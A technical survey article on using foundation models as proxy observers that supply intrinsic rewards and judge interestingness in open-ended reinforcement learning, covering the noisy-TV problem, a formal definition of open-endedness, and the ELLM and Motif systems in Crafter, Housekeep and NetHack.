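# Foundation models as proxy observers: supplying reward and judging interestingness in open-ended reinforcement learning

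## What a proxy observer is and why open-ended learning needs one

Open-ended reinforcement learning aims to train agents that keep acquiring new skills for as long as they run, whereas ordinary training ends once an agent has mastered its task. A rich environment holds far more possible outcomes than any agent can pursue, and most are useless, so something has to pick out the few worth pursuing. A person could choose them, but hardly at the pace of training. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), most experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames of video-game play. A proxy observer is a model inside the training loop that judges outcomes or tasks in the person's place. Recent systems use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad human-made data, for this role. It may be a language model or a vision-language model, which takes images or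 video together with text.

### Rewards from outside and from within

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and takes an action. The environment then changes and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy, π(a | o), gives the probability of each action a given the observation o. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count less.

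A reward that the environment or the task supplies is extrinsic, for example a point for reaching the exit of a maze. Such rewards are often rare. An agent that begins by acting at random may never reach the exit, and then it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the training method computes for itself. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total at step t as

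$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

where the superscripts mark the extrinsic and the intrinsic part and β sets the weight of the intrinsic one.

Adding a curiosity bonus to a sparse reward can determine whether an agent learns a task at all. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put agents into a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the last. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal in any trial. Agents that also earned a bonus when they predicted the consequences of their actions badly typically learned to reach it every time. The same study also removed the extrinsic reward and let agents play Atari games on curiosity alone. They outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the games with one way of encoding the screen and in 70 per cent with another. Burda and colleagues suggest that this worked because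 game designers lay out levels so that whatever is new leads the player onward. If so, the curious agents benefited from decisions people had already made about what was interesting when they built the games. In an open-ended environment, novelty is not guaranteed to lead onward in this way.

### The noisy television

There are two common ways to express novelty as a formula. One is to count visits, so that the reward for entering a state s shrinks with the number of earlier visits n(s), for instance as 1/√n(s). When states are camera images, almost none recurs exactly, so counting also needs a rule for which states are alike. The other way is to reward surprise. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation, and the reward is the size of the model's error.

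The standard argument against rewarding surprise is a thought experiment called the noisy television, in which the agent's world contains a screen showing static. Watching the screen never makes the next frame predictable, so the agent's prediction error never falls, and an agent that maximises this error stays in front of the screen forever. In their random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues attribute the problem to prediction error having several causes. A model may err because it has seen too few similar examples, because the thing it predicts is random, because it is too limited for the task, or because its training has gone badly. Only the first cause marks a place worth exploring, but the reward does not distinguish it from the others. Researchers call uncertainty that more data would remove epistemic, and uncertainty that no data can remove aleatoric. *BAMDP Shaping*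 (2024) classes the television-watching policy as reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

Researchers have since built the thought experiment. When Burda and colleagues added a television to their maze, along with an action that changed its channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents did come to reach the goal consistently if the run went on long enough. A smaller and cleaner test comes from Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*. Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half always displays the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which a model can learn; each cell in the other half draws a fresh random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half. Agents that moved at random ended with an average error of 2.35. Agents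 that sought prediction error ended at 7.11, which is about what a model would get by guessing one half for every pixel. They had spent nearly all their time among the random cells and learned next to nothing about the others. (Random movement is a strong rival here, because the grid has no obstacles.)

The usual remedy is almost as old as the problem. As *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts, Jürgen Schmidhuber's early work of 1991 used prediction error as the reward, the difficulty with random environments soon appeared, and the first solution was to count as interesting only those errors that shrink over time. If e(θ) stands for the error of a model with parameters θ, and one training step takes the parameters from θ_t to θ_{t+1}, then the two rewards are

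$$r_t = e(\theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_t = e(\theta_t) - e(\theta_{t+1}).$$

Static yields no lasting improvement, so the expected reward for improvement falls toward zero in front of the screen. In practice, a single before-and-after comparison estimates improvement only roughly, and agents that used it in Bhaskara and Wang's grid ended at 2.94, still worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang's method, which reached 1.86, trains a second model to estimate the error that will remain however long training lasts, and subtracts that estimate. Hou and colleagues also train a second model, but theirs predicts the expected error before the latest update. On a simple control task with a car and a hill, their agents visited 76.5 per cent of the possible states without noise and 67.0 per cent when one action could replace the observation with random numbers. On the same task, a prediction-error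 method's coverage fell from 90.9 to 12.8 per cent.

Better statistics can reduce the problem of noise, but endless novelty that isn't worth watching is harder to deal with. *BAMDP Shaping* describes a novelty measure that would ignore a television screen flipping at random between a few preset pictures, but could keep an agent forever in front of one that showed an infinite series of new pictures, even if the series wasn't random. The second screen is not worth watching either, but no quantity in the agent's statistics measures this.

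### Tasks that an agent can learn and that nobody needs

The noisy television problem also arises when an agent practises explicit tasks, such as "go to a red ball" or "collect wood". A curriculum is the rule that decides which tasks the agent practises and when. Writing one by hand requires knowing how hard every task is for the agent at every stage, which is infeasible for a very large set of tasks, so researchers automate it. One approach favours tasks with high regret, the difference between the best known return for a task and the agent's average return. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI* that in highly random environments this approach can favour tasks with random outcomes over learnable ones.

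Learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task, avoids that trap. The success rate doesn't change on tasks the agent already performs reliably or on tasks that are far too hard for it, so practice concentrates on tasks at the edge of its ability. But learning progress doesn't measure whether a task is worth learning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations indefinitely. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so the agent's success rate on it rises. Filtering an infinite set of tasks for learnability can still leave an infinite set, most of it small variations on what the agent can already do.

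Zhang and colleagues argue against trying to improve the formula with a term for diversity or a penalty for resemblance to earlier tasks. They cite Goodhart's law, in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An agent rewarded for a diversity score may produce many solutions that differ on the surface but are all trivial. They propose consulting a foundation model instead. People constantly write about what they find interesting or dull, and a model trained on enough of that writing may have learned the distinction. It is uncertain whether training on text teaches this, and Goodhart's law applies to foundation models too, because a model's verdict is also a measure and becomes a target when an agent is trained on it.

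### A definition with an observer in it

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, defines open-endedness as a relation between a system and an observer. A foundation model used as a proxy observer would take the place of this observer. The system S produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃, …, such as aircraft designs, research papers, or successive versions of an agent's policy. The observer O has a statistical model that learns from the artifacts seen up to time t and predicts later ones. A loss ℓ(t, T) measures the error in predicting artifact T after learning only from the artifacts up to time t. The system is open-ended for this observer if and only if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

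Novelty means that a less predictable artifact always lies further ahead:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

If the observer stops learning at any time t, then for every later artifact there is a still later one that the frozen model predicts even worse. 𝔼 denotes the average over any randomness in the system's output.

Learnability means that a longer history makes any given artifact more predictable:

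$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall\, t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Here the artifact stays fixed while the observer keeps studying, and every additional stretch of history must improve the observer's prediction. Hughes and colleagues concede that this requirement is strict, and suggest a looser version in which more history is unlikely to make the prediction worse.

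Their example is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot grasp the principles, so the designs stay unpredictable however many it sees; they are novel to the mouse but not learnable. Each new design surprises a student of aerospace engineering, but having studied the earlier ones helps the student understand it, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aeronautics understands every design but finds none of them novel.

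If the television shows uniform random noise, the observer can learn at first, as its model approaches the uniform distribution. Novelty fails, however. The distribution never changes, so a frozen model has the same expected loss on all future frames. Now suppose that someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary distribution. Each switch may well surprise the observer, but earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so more history does not help and learnability fails. Neither television is open-ended, and both conditions are needed to exclude the two of them. In a real training run, the expected loss can only be estimated from samples, and Hughes and colleagues accept that an algorithm built on their definition might have to subtract an estimate of the noise, as the curiosity methods do.

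The observer's choice of loss determines what counts as interesting, a term that appears in neither condition, because the loss fixes which features of an artifact are worth predicting. A research student reading another laboratory's papers attends to the method and ignores the typeface. A typographer might do the reverse, and could reach a different conclusion about whether the laboratory's output is open-ended. In the silverware example, an observer whose loss records the exact position of every fork finds something to learn in each arrangement, while one whose loss records only which skills the agent has mastered finds nothing after the first few. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, the observer could discard the real artifacts and declare the system open-ended based on others that it made up.

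In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue that novelty and learnability are not enough, because an agent can keep generating novel and learnable policies without acquiring information that improves its performance. They propose to measure the least information about the environment that an agent needs to attain each level of expected reward, and to call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising that requirement at a linear rate. In a problem with a fixed, finite set of k actions, the requirement never exceeds log k, so the problem is not open-ended. Their objection is sound, and their definition is precise for the one-step decision problems the paper treats. But the definition assumes a reward that already ranks the outcomes, and open-ended learning is hard because there is no such ranking. The older definition remains in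 use, for example in the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which describes an open-ended system as one that continuously generates novel and learnable challenges.

### The observer moves inside

Hughes and colleagues allow any observer in their definition, but they treat humans as the most important ones because the aim is to produce artifacts that people value. A human observer stands outside the system, but the agent needs guidance during training, at every step or at least at every change of task. In their discussion of reinforcement learning, Hughes and colleagues therefore introduce the proxy observer, a component within the system that guides it towards what the true external observer will find novel and learnable. They note that simple quantities were used as proxies in the past, such as temporal-difference error, the gap between an agent's successive estimates of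 future reward. A foundation model could come closer to what a person would single out.

The appendix to the same paper uses the term in a slightly different sense. It considers whether an open-ended system can be its own observer, as when the Go program AlphaGo plays against itself and learns from its own discoveries. When a system uses such self-observation to improve itself, Hughes and colleagues call the observer a proxy, "for it no longer sits outside the system". Self-play in Go doesn't require predicting what anyone would find interesting, because the rules determine who wins, but a foundation model that directs exploration has to predict someone else's judgement and can be wrong.

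A proxy observer can reward outcomes or choose tasks. When it rewards outcomes, the model assesses what happened after the agent acted, and that assessment becomes an intrinsic reward. In Motif, for example, the reward comes from a language model's preferences between game messages. When it chooses tasks, as in OMNI, the model shapes the curriculum, and the task's own test determines whether the agent succeeds. Some systems do both.

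Mistakes have different consequences in each job. If a model that supplies rewards overrates a worthless outcome, training will push the policy towards that outcome, and the harder the agent optimises, the more reliably it will find whatever the model overrates. A model that only chooses tasks doesn't push the policy in this way. If it chooses badly, the agent wastes practice on dull tasks or misses good ones, but the environment still determines whether the agent has succeeded. This protection disappears when the model also writes the test of success.

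In both jobs, the model usually works differently from the formal observer. The formal observer learns from each artifact and has a loss that can be computed. A foundation model in a training loop typically has fixed parameters and outputs a judgment, such as "this outcome is better than that one" or "people would find this task interesting". Hughes and colleagues do list language models as judges of novelty and learnability among the practical ways to assess a system, alongside human feedback and a purpose-built predictive model. But the foundation model supplies an imitation of an observer's opinion, and the learning that would justify that opinion happens elsewhere, if at all.

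### Open-ended for the proxy and not for the person

Because open-endedness is relative to an observer, a system can be open-ended for the proxy but not for the person. Suppose every artifact has two parts, one that grows steadily more elaborate according to a discoverable pattern and one that never changes. If the proxy's loss scores only the elaborate part, both conditions for open-endedness can hold for the proxy. If the person cares only about the constant part, the person's expected loss is the same for every future artifact, so the novelty condition fails. The results differ because the two observers have different losses, even though neither has made a prediction error.

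Two observers with the same loss can also disagree about whether a sequence is open-ended if their abilities differ. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a person reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles. The sequence is novel and learnable until the reader's memory is full. The reader then starts to forget older articles, and having once studied derivatives doesn't help with the chain rule if the reader no longer remembers what a derivative is. An artificial observer with a larger memory could go on judging the same sequence open-ended long after the human could no longer follow it. Similarly, when a Go program improves through self-play, its style becomes increasingly strange, and an average player at some point stops learning from it while an expert still can. Greater ability can also make a sequence less open-ended to an observer, since an oracle that already knew perfect play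 would find nothing novel in the program.

Hughes and colleagues raise, but do not settle, the possibility that all reasonable observers might eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. If good prediction means something close to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, then observers who approximate it should converge. This is of little help in a training run, because the convergence concerns long-run predictions and the people who are supposed to benefit have limited memory and time. Observers who agree about what will happen next can also still disagree about what is worth predicting.

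Whether a particular foundation model is a good stand-in for particular people is an empirical question, and the answer may change as the agent trains and reaches outcomes unlike anything in the model's training data. People may also become less able to judge those outcomes. Hughes and colleagues argue that human observers need at least a partial understanding of new artifacts to oversee a system in an informed way, and that a system stops being open-ended for them once its products become too complex for them to understand. By then they are also badly placed to check the proxy, because that requires judging the same artifacts themselves.

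## Rewarding goals that a language model suggests: ELLM

ELLM, short for "Exploring with LLMs", is an early system in which a large language model (LLM) proposes goals suited to an agent's surroundings. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, designed it for pretraining, a phase in which the agent gets no extrinsic reward and must learn skills that may help with later tasks. The agent earns an intrinsic reward when a description of what it just did is close in meaning to one of the proposed goals. A much smaller text model scores the match by comparing these two short texts, and the LLM never examines the outcome.

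### From a caption to a reward

At each step, a program called the state captioner turns the observation into a caption listing what the agent sees, what it carries and which object it faces. A prompt combines this caption with the available actions, and the language model replies with k goals. ELLM deletes any goal that the agent has already achieved in the current episode, meaning the current run of the game. The agent then acts, and a second captioner describes the change in a caption c_t. An encoder E, here a pretrained model called SentenceBERT, converts the caption and each remaining goal g into vectors, which point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The reward is

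$$r_t=\begin{cases}\Delta_t & \text{if } \Delta_t>T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{where}\qquad \Delta_t=\max_{i}\ \frac{E(c_t)\cdot E(g_t^{i})}{\lVert E(c_t)\rVert\,\lVert E(g_t^{i})\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. T is a threshold the researchers set by hand. The agent can earn the reward by achieving any one of the suggested goals, because the formula takes the maximum over them.

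Suppose an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, is facing a tree, with a cow and a pond nearby. The language model suggests "chop tree", "attack cow" and "drink water". The agent has already drunk in this episode, so ELLM removes the last suggestion. Let T be 0.8 (this value and the similarities below are invented). The agent chops the tree and the captioner outputs "chop tree", which has a similarity of 1.0 to the first goal and 0.3 to the second, so the reward is 1.0. If the agent had planted a sapling instead, "place plant" might have scored 0.35 and 0.25, and the reward would have been zero, even if the sapling was useful. Once the agent has been rewarded for chopping the tree, chopping trees earns nothing for the rest of the episode. When Du and colleagues removed this rule, agents repeated a few easy goals and explored little else.

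### Which goals are worth suggesting

Du and colleagues want goals to be diverse, because a wide range is more likely to include something close to a later task. Goals should also respect common sense, meaning that they are feasible (chopping a tree, not drinking it) and are things people would want to do (drinking water, not walking into lava). They should also fit the context, so that "chop tree" is a goal only when a tree is in view.

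To check whether goals in Crafter showed common sense and fit the context, the researchers sorted all the goals the model suggested into four kinds, and separately did the same for the goals that earned a reward. They did this for their main prompt, which contained seven example goals, and for another with two.

| Kind of goal | Example | Suggested, main prompt | Rewarded, main prompt | Suggested, two-goal prompt | Rewarded, two-goal prompt |
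|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong for the context | mine stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Against common sense | mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Impossible in the game | place lava | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

Impossible goals do little damage, because the agent never achieves them and never collects the reward. Senseless goals that the agent can act out are worse, and they account for about a third of the rewards even under the main prompt. The agent earns these rewards because of how the researchers define success. In Crafter, the second captioner only names the action the agent chose, and the action counts as successful if the agent tried it in front of the right object. An agent that "mines" grass while facing grass therefore earns a reward.

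The paper reports no percentage for diversity, but its appendix gives some counts. The model suggested 51 different goals, 15 of them good, and the agent earned rewards for 21, of which 10 were good. Six of those ten were among the seven examples in the prompt, so the people who wrote the prompt deserve some of the credit. Agents explored about as well with a prompt that had only two example goals, even though fewer than half of their rewards went to good goals. Perhaps the useless goals mattered little because each was rewarded only once per episode. But that prompt also included nine written rules, one of which was to use knowledge of Minecraft, so it too contained human guidance.

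### Results in Crafter

Crafter has a tree of achievements in which, for example, a wooden sword requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The original game has a single "do" action whose effect depends on what the player faces. Du and colleagues replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed nonsense such as "drink furnace". The change deliberately favours methods that can tell sensible actions from nonsensical ones. They also made enemies easier to defeat and reduced the materials needed for the crafting table, though the methods ranked the same without these simplifications.

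Exploration was measured as the average number of different achievements per episode during pretraining. ELLM, with suggestions from OpenAI's Codex model, reached about 6. An oracle given every sensible goal in each situation, with exactly computed rewards, reached about 9. Three novelty-seeking methods all stayed below 3. Two are general-purpose methods, random network distillation and APT, which rewards states that lie far from their nearest neighbours among earlier ones. The comparison with the third, called Novelty, best isolates the language model's contribution. Novelty uses an exactly computed reward, given once per episode for any goal the game's vocabulary can express, sensible or not. ELLM had a cruder reward and still unlocked at least twice as many achievements, so the gain must come mainly from narrowing down the goals.

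Du and colleagues then tested whether pretraining helped with seven specific tasks, such as attacking a cow, making a wooden sword or placing two plants in a row. Continuing to train the pretrained policy worked badly for every method. Agents often unlearned what they knew, perhaps because rewards had suddenly become rarer. The researchers had more success when they trained a new agent and replaced half of its random exploratory actions with actions from the pretrained policy. ELLM was then the only method with some success on all seven tasks. The version of ELLM that did best on average also receives the goals as input, and it had an advantage because the researchers gave it the sequence of subgoals that each task requires. Results varied widely between tasks and between repeated runs. Mining stone was so hard that every method failed until the researchers added rewards for the intermediate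 steps.

### Results in Housekeep

Housekeep is a simulated home in which a robot must put misplaced objects where they belong. Crowd workers' answers determine the correct places, so the environment's own score reflects human common sense. Du and colleagues used four scenes, each with one room and five misplaced objects. The robot has only low-level actions such as turning, moving forward and picking up. The language model, an early InstructGPT model, answers a yes-or-no question about every pairing of an object with a possible place, rather than inventing goals. ELLM accepts a pairing if "yes" is more probable than "no".

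The model rejected wrong places reliably, with an accuracy between 87.6 and 94.0 per cent across the four scenes. It was less reliable at recognising right places, with 85.7 and 87.5 per cent accuracy in the first two scenes and 50 and 66.7 per cent in the others. During pretraining, ELLM agents rearranged more objects correctly than the novelty-seeking agents in three of the four scenes, but their lead was large only in the first two, where the model had recognised right places more accurately. When the researchers then trained agents on the true rewards, ELLM matched or beat the other methods.

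Some of the model's errors are debatable. It labeled a vase on the living-room table as acceptable and a pan in the living-room cabinet as unacceptable, and the crowd workers disagreed with it on both. Du and colleagues call the model's labels reasonable and suspect that people disagree among themselves. If so, the accuracy figures partly depend on whose judgments the benchmark used.

### The need for captions

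ELLM can reward only what its captioners can describe. In the main experiments, the captions came from the simulator's internal state and were always correct. No real environment provides such captions. Even these captions could not describe a row, so ELLM could not have taught the agent in advance to place plants in a row, which was one of the tasks.

To test a more realistic case, Du and colleagues trained a captioner for Crafter on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones, and lowered the threshold T to 0.5 because the new captions were more varied. The resulting reward missed 11 per cent of achievements on average. It missed every instance of "chop grass", because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) and not the action. The agent also often received rewards for things it hadn't done, especially when two achievements shared a word. For example, chopping a tree was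 very likely to earn the reward for chopping grass. Pretraining was less effective but still worked fairly well. This is encouraging, but the evidence is three runs in a game with few kinds of event.

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, object that a captioner prevents open-ended learning, because someone must know in advance which behaviours it should describe. They also object that ELLM handles only goals visible at a single moment, which excludes "open three containers". Their own agent, LMA3, needs no captioner, but only because it acts in a text-only kitchen. A language model reads the whole record of an episode, describes what the agent achieved and decides which goals it reached. One agent produced around 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes. A single run cost about 240 dollars in model calls, although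 each episode lasted just 25 steps. For worlds made of images, *SENSEI* (2025) avoids captions by having a vision-language model compare pictures directly.

### Missing, useless and impossible goals

Failing to suggest a useful goal can do more harm than suggesting a bad one. In Crafter, the model never proposed making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs for mining stone, so ELLM gave the agent no reason to learn this step, even though many later achievements depend on it. Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty reward, telling the model what the agent has achieved so far, or training it on the task. They also found that smaller models gave worse suggestions, so some of these gaps may close as models improve. But better models alone don't remove the problem. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) reports that a language-model agent that set its own goals was sensitive to prompt wording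 and kept generating the same tasks.

Impossible goals do little harm in ELLM, because the agent can earn its reward from any suggestion on the list. They do more harm when the agent commits a whole episode to one goal. In the text world of *MAGELLAN* (2025), 80 per cent of the goals are impossible, for different reasons. The goal may be to grasp a rabbit that isn't there, or to raise a carnivore when there is no plant for raising the herbivore it needs. An agent there has to learn why goals fail so that it can avoid similar ones it hasn't tried. *FATE* (2026) instead corrects the generator's output. It checks proposed robot tasks against the scene, repairs faulty ones before the robot starts and revises them again during execution. In its experiments, this greatly reduced the number of infeasible tasks while keeping the proposals varied.

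ELLM also suggests goals only for the agent's present situation. Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, argue that such guidance works only in the short term. Their agent learns a model of its world and practises in imagined sequences of events, where a goal suggested at the start can earn a reward many steps later. Each goal earns a reward only once per sequence, and that reward shrinks as the goal becomes familiar during training. Liu and colleagues report a Crafter score 21.1 per cent higher than that of the strongest rival method. Since they also replaced ELLM's learning algorithm with a more powerful one, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the change in rewards.

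### Similar wording is not success

The reward formula measures how similar two texts are, but similar texts can describe different outcomes. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu et al., 2024) gives the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". It also shows that similarity scores stay high when an instruction is negated, or when the agent has done only half of it or done the steps in the wrong order. In unmodified Crafter, the paper's variant of ELLM scored 10.8, lower than both an agent with only the game's own rewards (16.8) and one with an added novelty reward (19.7).

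This result counts against similarity rewards more than against ELLM itself. The variant followed instructions that experts had written in advance instead of goals suggested by a language model. It also had to match those instructions to video of the agent, which is harder than matching one short phrase to another. Huang and colleagues attribute ELLM's earlier success partly to its access to the game's internal state, which is fair. They also attribute it partly to a reduced action space, but Du and colleagues report enlarging the action space from 17 actions to 260.

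Huang and colleagues also found that rewarding an agent for things it hasn't achieved hurts learning more than failing to reward it for things it has. They therefore tried a stricter reward, a fixed amount given once and only above a high threshold. This raised the variant's score from 19.4 to 29.7 in a navigation task, but only from 10.8 to 11.1 in Crafter. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), however, agents that maximised a model's imperfect reward also improved on the true one, and the researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget.

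Judging meaning properly requires a stronger model, which would slow training. Du and colleagues estimate that querying the model for 5 million steps would take 27 hours if they didn't store and reuse its answers. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, trained for 2 billion steps in the dungeon game NetHack, where they considered ELLM infeasible. They built a version that needs less computation because it represents a text by its words and ignores their order. On standard tasks it came close to Motif's preference-based reward, although it failed completely without a bonus for novelty within the episode. They then gave it two opposite goals, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold. The two agents behaved almost identically, while rewards based on a language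 model's own labels produced agents that pursued different things.

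## Rewards from a language model's preferences over game messages: Motif

ELLM's reward measures how closely a description of an event resembles a suggested goal. Motif instead has a language model judge which of two events is better, and turns these judgments into a reward. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) tested Motif on the dungeon game NetHack in three phases. First, Llama 2 70B, a chat model from Meta, compared half a million pairs of game messages. A much smaller reward model then learned to reproduce these preferences. Finally, an agent trained on the reward model's outputs. The language model never plays the game and is not used after the agent starts training.

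### NetHack

NetHack draws its world in letters and symbols. The player moves turn by turn on a grid, and death is permanent. According to *MiniHack the Planet* (2021), winning requires the player to descend through more than 50 levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor and escape the way they came, with five difficult levels at the end. The game generates a new dungeon for every episode, so an agent can't memorise a route. Chance also affects many events, such as attacks on monsters. Episodes last ten to a hundred times as long as in the strategy game StarCraft II, according to *Dungeons and Data* (2022). People often need years to win for the first time, even with the game's wiki at hand. *BALROG* (2024) notes that agents without prior knowledge struggle because rewards are rare, the game is long and random, and it is hard to tell which action led to a later success.

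*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) turned NetHack into a testbed for reinforcement learning with a suite of tasks. In the score task, the agent's reward is the points the game awards for events such as killing a monster or reaching the next level. The staircase tasks reward the agent only for reaching a staircase, which in the harder versions is on the third or fourth level. The oracle task gives a reward of 50 for getting next to a character called the Oracle and nothing otherwise. All of these tasks take place early in the game, since even the Oracle is between the fifth and ninth levels.

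NetHack also prints short messages about events, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!". Motif uses these messages as captions, so it doesn't need a trained captioner or the simulator's internal state, which ELLM's main experiments relied on. But a message leaves out most of the situation, so the language model cannot see the map or the agent's health and inventory.

### Collecting preferences

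The first phase starts from about ten million observations collected by agents trained to maximise the game score. Klissarov and colleagues drew 500,000 random pairs from these and gave the language model the two messages in each pair. They prompted the model to summarise its knowledge of NetHack and the goal of the game, then analyse and compare the messages, and finally answer "1", "2" or "None". They included one sentence of guidance telling it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for example by killing monsters, collecting gold and descending stairs. A script extracts the answer and repeats the question if it can't find one. Around 90 per cent of pairs received a usable preference label, and the researchers left out the rest. In notes published with their code, they estimate 72 hours of graphics-processor time per 100,000 pairs, which comes to about 360 hours for the full set.

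Two of the model's answers gave sound labels for mistaken reasons, though only the label matters for training. In one, the model preferred a message reporting a staircase and an orcish helmet to "It's solid stone." because a staircase suggests a chance to descend, but this staircase leads up. The helmet alone would justify the choice. Klissarov and colleagues cite this answer as a clear case of the model anticipating progress, which gives the model too much credit. In the other, the model judged "It's solid stone." and a blank message equally unhelpful, but it thought the player was standing on a stone floor. The game prints that message when the player bumps into a wall.

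### From preference labels to a reward model

The reward model is a neural network r_φ with parameters φ. It reads a message o and outputs a number. The difference between the numbers for two messages determines the probability that the first is the preferred one:

$$P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2)=\frac{e^{\,r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{\,r_\phi(o_1)}+e^{\,r_\phi(o_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives "You find a hidden passage." a value of 2 and "It's solid stone." a value of 0 (invented values). The probability that the hidden passage is preferred is then e²/(e² + 1) = 7.389/8.389, or about 0.881. If the two values were equal, the probability would be 0.5.

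Training adjusts φ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the reward model gives a low probability to the answer that the language model actually chose. For one pair with label y, the loss is

$$\ell(\phi)=\begin{cases}-\log P_\phi(o_1\succ o_2) & \text{if } y=1\\[2pt] -\log P_\phi(o_2\succ o_1) & \text{if } y=2\\[2pt] -\tfrac12\big[\log P_\phi(o_1\succ o_2)+\log P_\phi(o_2\succ o_1)\big] & \text{if } y=\text{None}\end{cases}$$

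and training minimises its average over all labelled pairs. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.881 ≈ 0.13 if the language model chose the hidden passage, and −ln 0.119 ≈ 2.13 if it chose the stone. Choosing the stone would therefore produce a much larger correction. If the model answered "None", the loss is 1.13, and it can fall to 0.69 by making the two values equal.

A single label only ranks two messages, but many labels together show how strongly each message is preferred, because a message preferred in almost every comparison ends up with a higher value than one preferred half the time. The reward model can also score messages that the language model never compared, and it is fast enough to run at each of the two billion training steps.

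### The threshold and the count

The loss depends only on differences, so adding 100 to every value would leave it unchanged. The raw values therefore have no natural zero. Before using them, Klissarov and colleagues subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. If r̂ is the result, the agent's intrinsic reward at step t is

$$r_t^{i}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\hat r(o_t)}{N(o_t)^{3}} & \text{if } \hat r(o_t)\ge \varepsilon\\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

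where N(o_t) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, and ε is the median value, so the lower half of the distribution earns nothing.

The threshold removes noise at the bottom of the ranking but also discards some information. The lowest-ranked messages include several that describe real mistakes, such as kicking one's own kitten, along with meaningless ones such as "Core dumped." After the threshold, the agent gets zero reward for kicking the kitten, the same as for any other unhelpful event, rather than a penalty.

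The count prevents the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. A message that earns a reward of 1.6 the first time it appears earns 0.2 the second time and about 0.06 the third. When the researchers removed the count, training on the score task failed. The language model favours handling armour and weapons, which is useful in NetHack because equipment makes a character stronger. But the agent had no actions in that task for using these objects, so it looped endlessly trying to use them.

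The agent then trains on a weighted sum of this intrinsic reward and the task's extrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward has a weight of 0.1. The extrinsic reward has a weight of 0.1 in the score task and 10 in the others, where the agent rarely receives it.

### Higher scores without training on the score

Agents trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward reached a higher average game score over ten runs than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both did better still. Random network distillation and two other novelty-seeking methods brought no significant improvement over training on the score alone, even after tuning. With Motif, giving the score more weight in the combined reward eventually lowered the scores agents reached, until they did no better than agents trained without a language model.

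Agents trained on the game's score hurry down the dungeon, meet monsters too strong for them and die. Motif's reward encourages agents to survive and gain experience. Agents trained on both rewards die sooner than those trained on Motif's alone, but they go deeper, have better combat skills and collect more gold and points.

Agents trained with Motif's intrinsic reward also killed their pets less often, 33.4 per cent of the time (plus or minus 25) compared with 99.4 per cent for agents trained on the score. Every player begins with a pet that helps to kill monsters, but killing it earns points and stops it from making kills that would have earned the agent points. Most people would not kill the pet, so the language model's preferences moved behaviour towards human intuition, though evidently not in every run.

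It would be too strong to conclude that these agents managed without the score. The prompt told the language model to favour it, and the messages came from agents trained on it. Zheng and colleagues point out that Motif therefore cannot work where no reward exists from which to collect such data, and that the collection took an extra billion steps of play. (Their own system has the language model label the agent's experience during training.)

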